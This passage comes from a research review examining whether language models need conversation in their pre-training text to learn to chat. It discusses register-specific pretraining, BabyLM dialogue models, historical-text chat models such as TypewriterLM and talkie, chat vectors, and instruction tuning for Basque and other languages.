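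Some of the news comes from governments. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2, another large web collection. The shares are lower for Russian (1.0%) and Chinese (0.2%), which also have plenty of state media but far more other web pages.

Yiddish is an exception, with 20% of its documents labelled as interactive discussion, so small languages don't always lack conversational text. But even a normal share of a small collection is very little text. HPLT 3.0 contains 3.2 billion tokens of Basque in total, about a hundredth of the English forum text that Myntti and colleagues counted.

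### One model for each register

Myntti and colleagues used the register labels to train separate models on single registers, in addition to those trained on mixtures, keeping the network and training procedure the same. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. Only 32 billion tokens of spoken text were available, so that model was trained on the same text about three times. The scores below are averages over nine multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

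| Pre-training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All registers, unfiltered | 45.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained only on news did worse than the one trained on forums. That is a disadvantage for languages like Nepali and Somali, whose web text is mostly narrative, and it also makes the case for filtering out conversation look weaker. The model trained only on forum text scored within three points of the one trained on the full mixture on tests unrelated to conversation.

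Adding conversation to a mixture also lowered the score only slightly. A mixture of instructions, description, opinion and narrative scored 47.2%. Adding discussion lowered this to 46.4%, and adding both discussion and spoken text lowered it to 46.5%. The drop may be due to the model seeing less text from the other registers, since the total stayed at 100 billion tokens. Each score comes from a single trained model, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.8 points is more than chance.

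The averages don't show differences between tasks. The model trained on instructions beat almost all the others on questions about handling physical objects, but was among the worst at general knowledge. The model trained on narratives did well on questions about social situations, but barely beat guessing on the harder of two sets of science questions. The text a model was trained on affected what it could do, often in predictable ways.

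Myntti and colleagues point out that their benchmarks put the lyrics model at a disadvantage because none of them tests poetry. The forum model was at a similar disadvantage because none of them tests conversation either.

### A model trained only on dialogue

Other researchers have tested the effects of dialogue directly, with much smaller models. Many of them take part in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears. At this scale, researchers can choose all of the training text.

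In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained llamalogue, a model with 135 million parameters, on 10 million words of talk between children and their caregivers. They took the transcripts from the CHILDES archive, split them into sets of three consecutive turns involving at least two speakers, and kept the speaker labels. In a typical example, a child says that something is "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

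To test it, they used minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one controlled respect. Here both texts begin with the same caregiver's line, $x$. One continues with the child's real reply, $y$, and the other with a reply, $y'$, that a child gave somewhere else in the archive. The model passes if

$$p(y\mid x)>p(y'\mid x)$$

Suppose the mother asks "Where's your other shoe?" The real reply is "under the bed" and the random one is "want more juice". The two replies must be the same length, here three words, because longer text tends to have a lower probability whatever it says. The researchers also removed pairs in which the child repeated one of the caregiver's words, so a model couldn't pass just by spotting repetition.

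Both replies are things that real children said, so knowing how children talk in general gives the model no advantage. It has to recognise some connection between the question and the answer. The test therefore measures answering, the first of the four parts of chat behaviour, and hardly measures wording.

Guessing would get 50%. Llamalogue got 64.3%, compared with 58.1% for a baseline model from the competition's organisers, which had read the full BabyLM corpus of speech, books and other text. On standard tests the order was reversed:

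| Test | Llamalogue | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the real reply (same number of words) | 64.3 | 58.1 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 56.1 | 72.2 |
| Grammar, using only words found in CHILDES (Zorro) | 65.5 | 77.7 |
| Telling words from invented non-words | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| Language understanding after fine-tuning (SuperGLUE and GLUE) | 51.8 | 67.9 |

BLiMP and Zorro also consist of minimal pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, so llamalogue's 56.1% on BLiMP is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Unfamiliar vocabulary explains part of the low score, since llamalogue did better on Zorro, but it can't explain all of it, because the baseline was still well ahead there.

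This comparison covers only two models, and they differed in more than register. The baseline was trained on more varied text, which should help with grammar. Llamalogue was trained on the same archive that supplied the test, which should help it choose replies. The baseline had also seen conversation, since about 30% of the BabyLM corpus is speech directed at children. Still, the result shows that training on a narrow range of dialogue can give a model a measurable advantage in dialogue while leaving it considerably worse elsewhere.

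Earlier experiments with speech to children, which Padovani and colleagues review, gave mixed results. On the Zorro grammar test, a model with 5 million parameters trained on 5 million words of such speech matched RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion words. In one study of English, French and German, models trained on speech to children did worse than Wikipedia-trained models on many grammar tests. In another, which covered five languages and presented the text in an order inspired by child development, they did better by over 10%. Results evidently depend a great deal on the choice of test, and models trained on speech to children tend to score higher on tests built from its vocabulary.

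### Rewarding better replies

Padovani and colleagues then tried to improve llamalogue's replies in two ways. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a preferred and a rejected reply to the same line and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They trained the model on 18,000 pairs of real and random replies and tested it on 8,000 held-out pairs. In a second version of the DPO training, the preferred replies came from Llama 3.2, a much larger model with 3 billion parameters, prompted to answer like a young child.

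The other method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of on-policy training. The researchers tried four reward functions to rate llamalogue's own replies to caregivers' lines. All scores below are percentages of pairs in which the model preferred the real reply.

| Further training | Replies matched by words | Replies matched by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| DPO with children's real replies | 68.4 | 67.6 |
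| DPO with replies written by Llama 3.2 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| PPO, rewarding shared words with a Llama reply | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| PPO, rewarding similar meaning to a Llama reply | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| PPO, rewarding a score from the model OLMo 2 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| PPO, rewarding replies that Llama finds probable | 63.7 | 62.4 |

Only DPO with real replies made much difference. It raised the dialogue score by four points using about 245,000 tokens, compared with 10 million words of pre-training. So fine-tuning could improve dialogue even in a model pre-trained only on dialogue. But the improvement was narrow, since the training and test pairs had the same form and the grammar scores hardly changed.

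Synthetic examples may do little to make up for missing conversation. During training, the model learned to separate replies written by Llama from random ones even more sharply than it separated real replies from random ones, but this barely helped with real dialogue. One likely reason is that Llama's replies looked different from children's speech and weren't matched in length, so a model could tell the two apart by style alone, without using what the mother had said.

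PPO left every version slightly worse, but that is weak evidence against on-policy training in general. The reward sometimes collapsed during training, and the researchers, who call the work a pilot study, didn't search systematically for good settings. Two of the rewards also compared llamalogue's reply with a single reply from Llama. A child who is asked what she wants for lunch could sensibly say dozens of things, most of which share no words with Llama's reply.

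### Conversation as fine-tuning data

Padovani and colleagues put the dialogue into pre-training and used preferences afterwards. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) used SFT and compared conversation with questions and answers as training data. They pre-trained models with 100 and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, including speech to children, books, film subtitles, telephone conversations and the plain-English edition of Wikipedia.

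The conversational examples came from the Switchboard collection of telephone conversations. Each turn served as the reply to the turn before it and as the prompt for the next one, which gave 38,802 examples. As in ordinary SFT, the loss covered only the reply. But nearly every turn was the reply in some example, so the models trained on the words of both speakers, whereas SFT on an ordinary chat dataset leaves the users' turns out of the loss.

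For the other dataset, a version of Llama 3.2 wrote three questions and answers in language suitable for a child about each Simple Wikipedia article, producing 97,697 examples. Capone and colleagues fine-tuned models on each dataset alone, on a mix of both, and on one after the other in each order.

The differences were small. The researchers then trained the models further on each language-understanding task. On each task, at least one fine-tuned version beat the pre-trained model, but no version did so consistently. Fine-tuning on the two datasets in sequence gave the steadiest results, and fine-tuning on Switchboard alone gave the weakest. Tests without further training, such as grammar and word formation, showed no clear trend for or against SFT. The version fine-tuned only on the questions and answers did best on these tests.

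These results don't show that conversation makes poor fine-tuning data. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test conversational or generative ability, which one would expect Switchboard to improve. The models' pre-training text also included the same telephone calls, so SFT showed them the same material again in a new arrangement.

### The missing comparison

These experiments make it plausible that a model's skill in a register depends on pre-training on text in that register. They provide much less evidence about whether SFT can teach that skill later. Myntti and colleagues varied the pre-training text but did no fine-tuning on conversations. Padovani and colleagues fine-tuned a model pre-trained only on dialogue, and Capone and colleagues fine-tuned models that had all been pre-trained on some dialogue.

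A direct test would measure how well a model converses, $s(c,n)$, while varying both $c$, the number of tokens of conversation in its pre-training text, and $n$, the number of example conversations used to fine-tune it. If the strong form of the sceptics' claim is right, $s(0,n)$ will stay low however large $n$ becomes. If the weak form is right, $s(0,n)$ may rise, but it will stay below $s(c,n)$ for $c > 0$ or need a much larger $n$ to catch up. If it does catch up, the experiment would also show how many fine-tuning conversations make up for a billion missing tokens of forum text.

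The score would have to come from actual conversations, because choosing the more likely of two replies is much easier than writing one. A model can assign "under the bed" a higher probability than "want more juice" and still produce nonsense when it writes its own reply. Such a comparison also wouldn't require the model to use what the user said three messages earlier.

Model size is another difficulty. In the Pythia experiment, the model with 160 million parameters barely learned to take turns from 10,000 conversations, even though its pre-training text included chat logs. If a BabyLM-sized model pre-trained without conversation also failed to learn, its size would be enough to explain the failure. The 1.71-billion-parameter models that Myntti and colleagues trained would be a better place to start. Fine-tuning the news model and the forum model on the same conversations would take very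 little processor time compared with the roughly 11,000 hours used to pre-train each of them.

Even then, a model trained on "news only" could have read some conversation, because news stories quote people and register labels are unreliable. If discussion made up 6.5% of a collection and a filter missed a fifth of it, the remaining 1.3% would be about a thousand times the share of text labelled as dialogue in TypewriterLM's training corpus. By the earlier calculation with a mixture of registers, a far smaller share could be enough for a few examples to get the model to use the discussion register, provided it had learned that register properly. Text from before 1913 contains no online chat, so it doesn't need this filter.

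## Chat models built from historical text

Several groups have trained language models only on text printed before a chosen date and then taught them to chat. Historians and social scientists want such models because knowledge of later events can't influence their answers. The models are also close to a test of the strong form of the sceptics' claim, since text from before 1931 contains no forum threads or chatbot conversations. If pre-training had to include such text, no amount of SFT should turn one of these models into a chat model.

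Old text contains talk but hardly any records of casual conversation. Besides the debates and trials, the corpus that Luo and colleagues built for TypewriterLM includes 31 million tokens from a literary collection, including plays and letters. Before sound recording, clerks wrote down what people said in court and in parliament, and novelists and playwrights invented most of the rest. Even the small corpus labelled as dialogues consists of literary and teaching works, none later than 1760.

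Before fine-tuning, these models only continue text, as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) notes of a base model trained on Polish from before 1918. Some old text, however, is close to a chat format. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century. Given a prompt that meant roughly "Someone asked: can a cat be emperor? The answer:", the model continued with "Yes", a new question about sacrificing to cats, and an answer to that question. Classical Chinese books contain many teaching dialogues in this form, so the words for "the answer" already work as a crude chat template, but nothing has trained the model to stop after one answer.

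### Replies assembled from old books

The obvious way to fine-tune a historical model is to use modern example conversations, but those would bring in modern words and ideas. Luo and colleagues avoided this with what they call lexically grounded instruction tuning. Every response comes from a passage $p$ in a document printed before 1913. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in that passage and $A$ is a short list of function words, such as "the", "this" and "thou", a checking program accepts a response $y$ only if

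$$\text{words}(y)\subseteq V(p)\cup A$$

Numbers must also appear in the passage. The program allows changed word endings and repairs to words that the scanning software split in two, and it discards everything else.

Suppose the passage is "Boil the cod gently for twenty minutes, and serve it with oyster sauce." The response "Boil it gently for twenty minutes" would pass. "Simmer it for twenty minutes" would fail because "simmer" isn't in the passage, and so would a reply that opened with "Happy to help!" The rule excludes modern chatbot phrasing, but it also excludes most of what makes a reply sound conversational. A model fine-tuned this way can therefore learn to answer, but its answers will sound like the books they came from.

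Luo and colleagues built two datasets under this rule. For History-LIMA, they used a language model to rank candidate responses and kept the top 1,000. Claude Opus, a modern model from Anthropic, then wrote an instruction to fit each one, and human annotators checked the instructions for anachronisms. Following LIMA, they added 30 multi-turn dialogues. Half came from catechisms and from literary exchanges by authors such as Dickens and the ancient satirist Lucian. The other half came from parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with the assistant's lines taken word for word from the speeches. These debates are real exchanges between two people, though a minister answering the opposition is an unusual model for a helpful assistant.

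The second dataset, History-SelfInstruct, is much larger, with 287,860 pairs. To build it, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their own base model on the 1,000 History-LIMA pairs to write a question for a given response. They ran this model on a large collection of responses drawn from old books, then used a language-model judge to discard the incoherent results. Modern models contributed only Claude's 1,000 instructions and the judge's choices.

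They then fine-tuned TypewriterLM separately on each dataset using LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. They tested whether the model knew of a historical event and could explain it and give its year. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers. Under strict marking, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. Relaxed marking didn't require the year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about events before each model's cutoff, and includes two models discussed again below.

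| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| talkie, after all its further training | 34.5 | 53.3 |

About a thousand examples more than tripled TypewriterLM's relaxed score, and using 280 times as many did not raise it further. The increase amounts to about 80 scattered events. A thousand short extracts probably covered far fewer, so the base model must have learned most of the facts from its books. Fine-tuning taught it to produce them when asked. This fits the pattern LIMA led one to expect and extends it to a model that had never seen the web.

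The tuned model's replies reflect the style of its training text. Asked what the word "coach" means, it replied that "a coach is a covered vehicle for the conveyance of passengers" and went on to discuss the number of wheels and horses. It answered like a dictionary, which suits a question about a word's meaning but would suit few other questions.

TypewriterLM's ability to follow instructions is harder to judge, because the other historical models are weak too. Luo and colleagues compared its replies with those of GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, on 376 general requests that a person in 1913 could have answered. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version of TypewriterLM tuned on History-LIMA won 46.5% of the comparisons, and the version tuned on the larger set won 42.0%. GPT-1900 has fewer than half as many parameters, but it was fine-tuned on replies that a modern model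 had written freely. Those replies may have taught it something that passages from old books didn't, or GPT-4o-mini may have favored replies in a modern style.

They also used 263 prompts from IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check. Neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900. GPT-1900 followed only 15.4% of individual instructions under strict scoring, and talkie followed 22.6%. The random network in the task-complexity study reached 26.6% on the full test with the help of a program written for the purpose. The prompts and methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but none suggests that any of these models follows precise instructions well.

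Fine-tuning on the small set also made the model worse at predicting text, which the win rates don't measure. Luo and colleagues tested how well each version predicted descriptions of events before 1913. The base model needed 1.24 bits per byte of text, the version tuned on the large set needed 1.23, and the version tuned on History-LIMA needed 1.96. The History-LIMA version went through its 1,030 examples fifteen times, while the other tuned version saw each example once, and that much repetition probably damaged the model's general grasp of the language. Developers who have very few conversations in the target language may be tempted to repeat them, and this result suggests that doing so is risky.

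None of these tests went beyond a single exchange, so it is unknown whether the 30 dialogues from Lucian, Dickens and Parliament helped TypewriterLM hold longer conversations. In the original LIMA experiment, 30 dialogues made a large difference to longer conversations.

### Etiquette manuals, then a modern judge

The most capable of these chat models is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English printed before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The corpus includes books, newspapers, magazines, patents and case law. They then trained talkie further in three stages.

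The first stage was SFT on historical material with a regular structure: etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. Such books are easy to turn into request-and-reply pairs. For example, a recipe's title becomes the request and the recipe becomes the reply. Etiquette manuals consist largely of answers to questions a guest might ask, and letter-writing manuals supply sample letters for particular occasions. This structure makes the books much more useful than ordinary dialogue for training an assistant, although they are not written as conversations.

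For the second stage, Levine and colleagues generated new prompts for summarising documents, answering direct questions and holding multi-turn conversations. They used an on-policy form of DPO: talkie wrote the responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training raised the probability of the preferred ones. On prompts held back from training, the judge's average rating of talkie's instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

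The starting rating of 2.0 is poor, and it is more informative here than the later 3.4 because it shows roughly what SFT on old manuals achieved without further help. The rise to 3.4 shows that the same network could become a better assistant. Some of the rise may be specific to this judge, since the same model supplied both the training signal and the score.

The judge only chooses among talkie's own responses and never writes any of them, but repeating this choice thousands of times in training can change a model's manner a great deal. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", as Levine and colleagues put it. The training text did contain lists, since household manuals from 1900 have numbered ones. But people in 1900 didn't answer a friend's question with bullet points, and the most likely explanation is that the judge kept choosing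 replies laid out like those of a modern chatbot.

In the third and last stage, Levine and colleagues used another round of SFT to smooth out remaining faults in talkie's conversation. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in 2026, hold multi-turn conversations with talkie, and trained on the better ones. They describe the finished model as a conversation partner made without modern chat transcripts or instruction data. This is true of the first stage, but in the third, Claude wrote half of every training conversation. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use historical base models as judges in future.

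The chat model talkie is good enough for research with the public. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 240 people chatted freely with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then tried to predict the model's moral judgements. Those who used talkie were less inclined afterwards to think that the past was more moral than the present. But the experiment relied mainly on the prediction task, partly because talkie is less able to stay coherent over a long conversation. Yakura and colleagues attribute this to talkie's size. The lack of conversation in its training text could also be to blame, because keeping track of turns is the part of chat behaviour one would expect to fail if a model was trained on too little conversation. The experiment could not distinguish between these two explanations.

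A much larger version of talkie may settle some of this. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. When Yakura and colleagues described the field later that year, the 13-billion-parameter version was still one of the largest historical models.

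### When modern models write the conversations

Mr. Chatterbox, the smallest of these projects, is a model with about 340 million parameters that Trip Venturella trained on 28,035 Victorian books, or 2.93 billion tokens. According to Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, Venturella first tried using dialogue from the plays of Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they yielded too few pairs of lines. Extracting dialogue from the books gave poor results. Venturella then had two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, write synthetic conversations, and SFT on those worked.

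Novels make bad training data for an assistant because their characters evade questions, quarrel and allude to things that the narrator described pages earlier. If one character asks "Have you seen the letter?", another might reply "You promised never to speak of it", which works as dialogue but doesn't answer the question. Extracting only the two lines also leaves out the narrator's description. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of dialogue but few exchanges of the kind a chat model needs, where one person wants something and the other supplies it.

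Even with synthetic conversations, Mr. Chatterbox is bad at chatting. When Willison asked it how to behave at dinner, it addressed him as "My good fellow" and expressed surprise that such trivialities could interest him. The reply sounds like a Victorian gentleman in conversation but doesn't answer the question, the opposite of the Faroese reply, which was about lamb soup but used the language of a statute. Willison blames the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or around 7 billion tokens for this model, and he suspects that a useful conversational partner would need at least four times the text that Venturella had.

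A replication of the project measured the effect of each training stage. Its model card, *Mr. Chatterbox (340M)*, describes a 352-million-parameter network trained on British Library books from 1800 to 1899 and then on conversations written by Claude Haiku. The developer fixed a set of 25 prompts before any fine-tuning. A language model scored each version's replies on whether they responded to the prompt, kept to a nineteenth-century register, and came to an end.

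| Version | Responsive | In register | Ends properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 84% | 0% |
| Tuned on single exchanges | 56% | 96% | 96% |
| Tuned on a cleaned mixture of conversations (the released model) | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| With a second stage of tuning | 84% | 16% | 100% |
| Second stage with a corrected learning rate | 64% | 96% | 92% |

With 25 prompts, two replies can move a figure by 8 points, so most of the differences between the tuned versions mean little. The base model almost never responded to the prompt and never stopped. Fine-tuning on single exchanges changed both, and these changes are too large to dismiss. SFT alone therefore taught a small model, pre-trained only on old books, to answer and to end its replies at least some of the time.

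The other large change after the second stage was in register, which fell from 92% to 16%. The version that answered most often now sounded mostly like a modern assistant instead of a Victorian. The developer traced the drop to a fault in the learning rate. Correcting it restored the register but lowered responsiveness by 20 points, and the developer released this less responsive model to keep the Victorian register. Anyone fine-tuning a model in a small language could face the same trade-off, because example conversations teach a way of speaking as well as the habit of answering. If a machine translated the examples or a large English-centred model wrote them, the fine-tuned model may answer more often but sound less like a native speaker.

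The evaluation also didn't show how the model handles long contexts. The model always stopped on short prompts, but in later tests with long contexts it kept generating until it reached the 256-token limit. Fine-tuning had taught it to reply as somebody, but not to keep a consistent identity. When asked who it was, it gave three incompatible answers, saying that it had no body, that it corresponded by post, and that it was a man of business with a wife.

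GPT-1900's replies also came from a modern model, so its ability to chat is weak evidence about what old text can supply. There is less evidence about Ranke-4B. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes it as a family of models with 4 billion parameters, each trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. According to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the project's documentation, its developers aim at "uncontaminated bootstrapping", which means adding the ability to chat while interfering as little as possible with the judgements the model learned in pre-training. The chat template reportedly replaces the user and the assistant with a questioner and a respondent, which is sensible because a reader in 1913 would have known what a respondent was but not what a chatbot was. As of May 2026 the developers had not released the models, so outsiders couldn't check how much of their manner survived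 the tuning.

### Admitting ignorance

A good conversational partner says so when they don't know something. The Classical Chinese model didn't, and Chen and colleagues looked into why. They measured its perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t})\Big)$$

Across 92 prompts of each kind, average perplexity was 31.3 for real historical events and 74.7 for invented ones. It was highest, at 132.8, when a real event included one invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and then presenting the art of flying. The complete real prompts appeared at most once in the training text, so the network must have distinguished real events from invented ones by something other than simple memorisation.

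None of this showed in the model's output. Given a prompt in which the envoy Zhang Qian brings home the art of flight, the model generated a continuation in which the emperor was greatly pleased. Chen and colleagues also counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" in the model's answers. These appeared in 8.3% of answers on familiar subjects and only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, whereas a careful speaker would hedge more on unfamiliar subjects. In the old texts, officials often open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer at length, so the phrase is a courtesy used by people who know the answer. The measurements came from seven stages of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call the reversal suggestive. The firmer result is that hedging never increased on unfamiliar subjects, even as the gap in perplexity widened during training.

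The lack of ordinary conversation in the model's books probably doesn't explain why it lacked this habit. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on four sizes of GPT-2, whose training text came from web pages linked on Reddit and contained plenty of people writing "I'm not sure". None of the four hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions either. Those phrases expressed the writers' uncertainty, so nothing in next-token training would connect them to the models' own.

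Pre-training on conversation therefore doesn't teach a model every conversational habit, but fine-tuning can teach at least the habit of stating confidence accurately. Chen and colleagues did no fine-tuning, but they cite Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who fine-tuned GPT-3 to state how confident it was and found that the stated levels matched its accuracy well. GPT-3's pre-training text included a great deal of English conversation. Fine-tuning the Classical Chinese model would show whether the habit can also be taught to a model that has learned expressions of uncertainty only as good manners.

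### How much the old text already supplied

A defender of the strong form could reasonably argue that these chat models don't refute it, because old text always contained some conversation. Catechisms, trial records and encyclopedias are full of questions with answers, and TypewriterLM's fine-tuning may have done little more than select that pattern.

In an experiment with talkie, Levine and colleagues tested whether historical models could learn to write Python, which does not appear in text from before 1931. They put example programs in the models' prompts and asked for new ones. The correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and models of the same design trained on web text did far better. The models learned from the prompt without changing their parameters, so the experiment doesn't test SFT. Still, TypewriterLM could answer questions about some 80 more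 events after a thousand examples, and the contrast suggests that question answering, unlike programming, was not entirely absent from old books.

But if catechisms and court records count as conversation, then so do the Gospels, parliamentary proceedings and the dialogue in news interviews. Hardly any written language would then lack conversation in the sense the strong form of the claim needs, so the claim would apply to almost no language. The remaining question is how much conversation the text contains, and historical English has plenty of text. Talkie's pre-training text is about eighty times the size of the whole Basque collection in HPLT 3.0. Fine-tuning has much less to select from in a language with a few hundred million tokens of news and scripture.

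The weak form predicts clumsier conversation, and these models do converse clumsily, but they have other handicaps that could also explain it. TypewriterLM's base model scored 43.3% on a test of easy school science questions, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 50.8%. Scanning errors are partly responsible. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on conventionally scanned old texts gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. A model trained on a lot of garbled text will converse badly whatever the register of the original writing.

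The tests are also biased against these models. Luo and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions about everyday activities in the prose of around 1800, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A judge model may similarly score a reply in good Edwardian English too low because it doesn't read like modern chat. This matters for small languages too, since a judge model trained on little text in a language may treat the style it was trained on as the correct one.

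Talkie has a partial control, a "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The two base models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. The twin did better on knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The natural next step would be to fine-tune both models on the same etiquette manuals and compare how well they converse. But Levine and colleagues released the twin as a base model, and their announcement describes further training only for talkie.

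If they tuned the twin and it rated well above 2.0 after the first stage, web text would have helped, but not necessarily because it contains conversations. The web pages also have no scanning errors and are written in the English that the judge and the users use. Separating these causes would require a third model, trained on web pages with the forums and comment threads removed.

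## Carrying chat behaviour from English into another language

Historical models have to learn to chat without any chat in their pre-training text, but a developer who wants a chat model for Basque or Greek can start from one that already chats well in English. Experiments since 2023 show roughly how much of this ability transfers to the new language.

### The chat vector

An early demonstration needed only subtraction and addition. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, took Llama 2, with parameters $\theta_{\text{base}}$, and the chat model that Meta had made from it, with parameters $\theta_{\text{chat}}$. They called the difference the chat vector:

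$$\tau=\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then continued the base model's pre-training on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, which gave new parameters $\theta_{\text{CP}}$, and added the vector to them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{CP}}+\tau$$

The Chinese text came from news, Wikipedia, educational materials, government reports, a dictionary and academic writing, all unlikely sources of casual talk. The method uses no Chinese example conversations, yet the resulting 13-billion-parameter model answered questions in Chinese. GPT-4 gave its replies to 80 translated questions an average score of 7.03 out of 10. The usual method, fine-tuning the same Chinese network on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses, scored 6.13, and combining the two methods scored 7.37.

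The vector also seems to have carried over the ability to recall earlier turns in a conversation. The 80,000 Chinese examples were all single exchanges, but a model with both the fine-tuning and the vector recalled a "lightning bolt" that the user had asked it to remember. Llama 2's chat version, after the Chinese pre-training and fine-tuning, did not recall it. This comparison comes from a single conversation, so it is only an illustration.

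Adding the vector also made the model more likely to reply in English. On a set of Chinese safety prompts, only 62.6% of its replies were in Chinese. When Huang and colleagues added the vector to a different model, Chinese-LLaMA, the figure was 20.9%. Adding only half the vector raised the share of Chinese replies to 99.9%, but the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Half the vector worked well only on a version already fine-tuned on Chinese examples, which scored 7.89 and always replied in Chinese.

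GPT-4's marks hid much of this problem. With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA averaged 7.07 out of 10 on the 80 questions, even though only 65% of its replies were in Chinese. If GPT-4 had given the other replies zero, the Chinese ones would have needed to average 10.9, so it must have given some credit to replies that many Chinese users couldn't read.

### A few examples in other languages

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, asked how many examples in a language a model needs before it will follow instructions in that language. They worked with PaLM 2, a Google model pre-trained on hundreds of languages. They translated 4,640 English examples, including LIMA's 1,000, into 11 other languages with Google Translate. Then they tuned a separate model on each of the twelve languages and tested each model on all twelve.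 Every model could follow some instructions in languages that its examples had not included.

They next replaced just 40 of the English examples with examples spread over the other 11 languages, three or four for each. This substantially improved the replies in those languages. In a similar experiment with only half the languages in the tuning set, a few dozen examples also improved replies in the languages that had none. Nobody could learn Estonian from four examples, so the examples must have brought out something PaLM 2 already had. (Around the same time, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, found that one model tuned on several languages did at least as well as separate models for each, for the same amount of computation.)

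The result applies to languages that the model already knew. Shaham and colleagues chose their languages from the 50 most common in PaLM 2's pre-training text. The training examples and test prompts were machine-translated, and a larger version of PaLM 2 judged the replies. Native speakers of four languages checked samples and mostly agreed that the models followed instructions well, but this doesn't show that a person would phrase the replies that way.

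Shaham and colleagues also noticed that their models always replied in the language of the instruction, unlike the LLaMA models in earlier work. They suspected that PaLM 2's more multilingual pre-training explained the difference.

Later work suggests that caution about other models was justified. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for replying in the wrong language, and tested for it in 15 languages. Given an Arabic prompt, a model may reply entirely in English, switch to English for some lines, or insert single English words. The problem was severe in Mistral's models and in the chat versions of Llama. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reported that Llama 3 8B still often changed language from one line to the next, mostly to English.

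Such tests run an automatic language identifier over each line. It can catch a reply in English, but it will pass a reply in stiff, bureaucratic Basque.

### Eighteen recipes for a Basque chat model

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, compared the available methods far more systematically for Basque. Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pre-training collections, contains about a thousandth as much Basque as English, and at the time there was no public set of example conversations in Basque.

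The experiments started from three models, each with 8 billion parameters: the Llama 3.1 base model, the same model after continued pre-training on Basque, and Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1. The training data included 3.5 billion tokens of plain Basque text from news sites, Wikipedia and web crawls. It also included a million English examples, in which the chat model wrote both the request and the reply after being given only the marker that opens a user's message. The Basque base model translated such examples into Basque to provide the third kind of data.

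Sainz and colleagues could pair three starting models with eight combinations of data, giving 24 possible recipes. They dropped those that would have retrained a model on data it had already seen, which left 18, including the unaltered chat model. When a recipe called for both plain text and examples, they trained on the two together.

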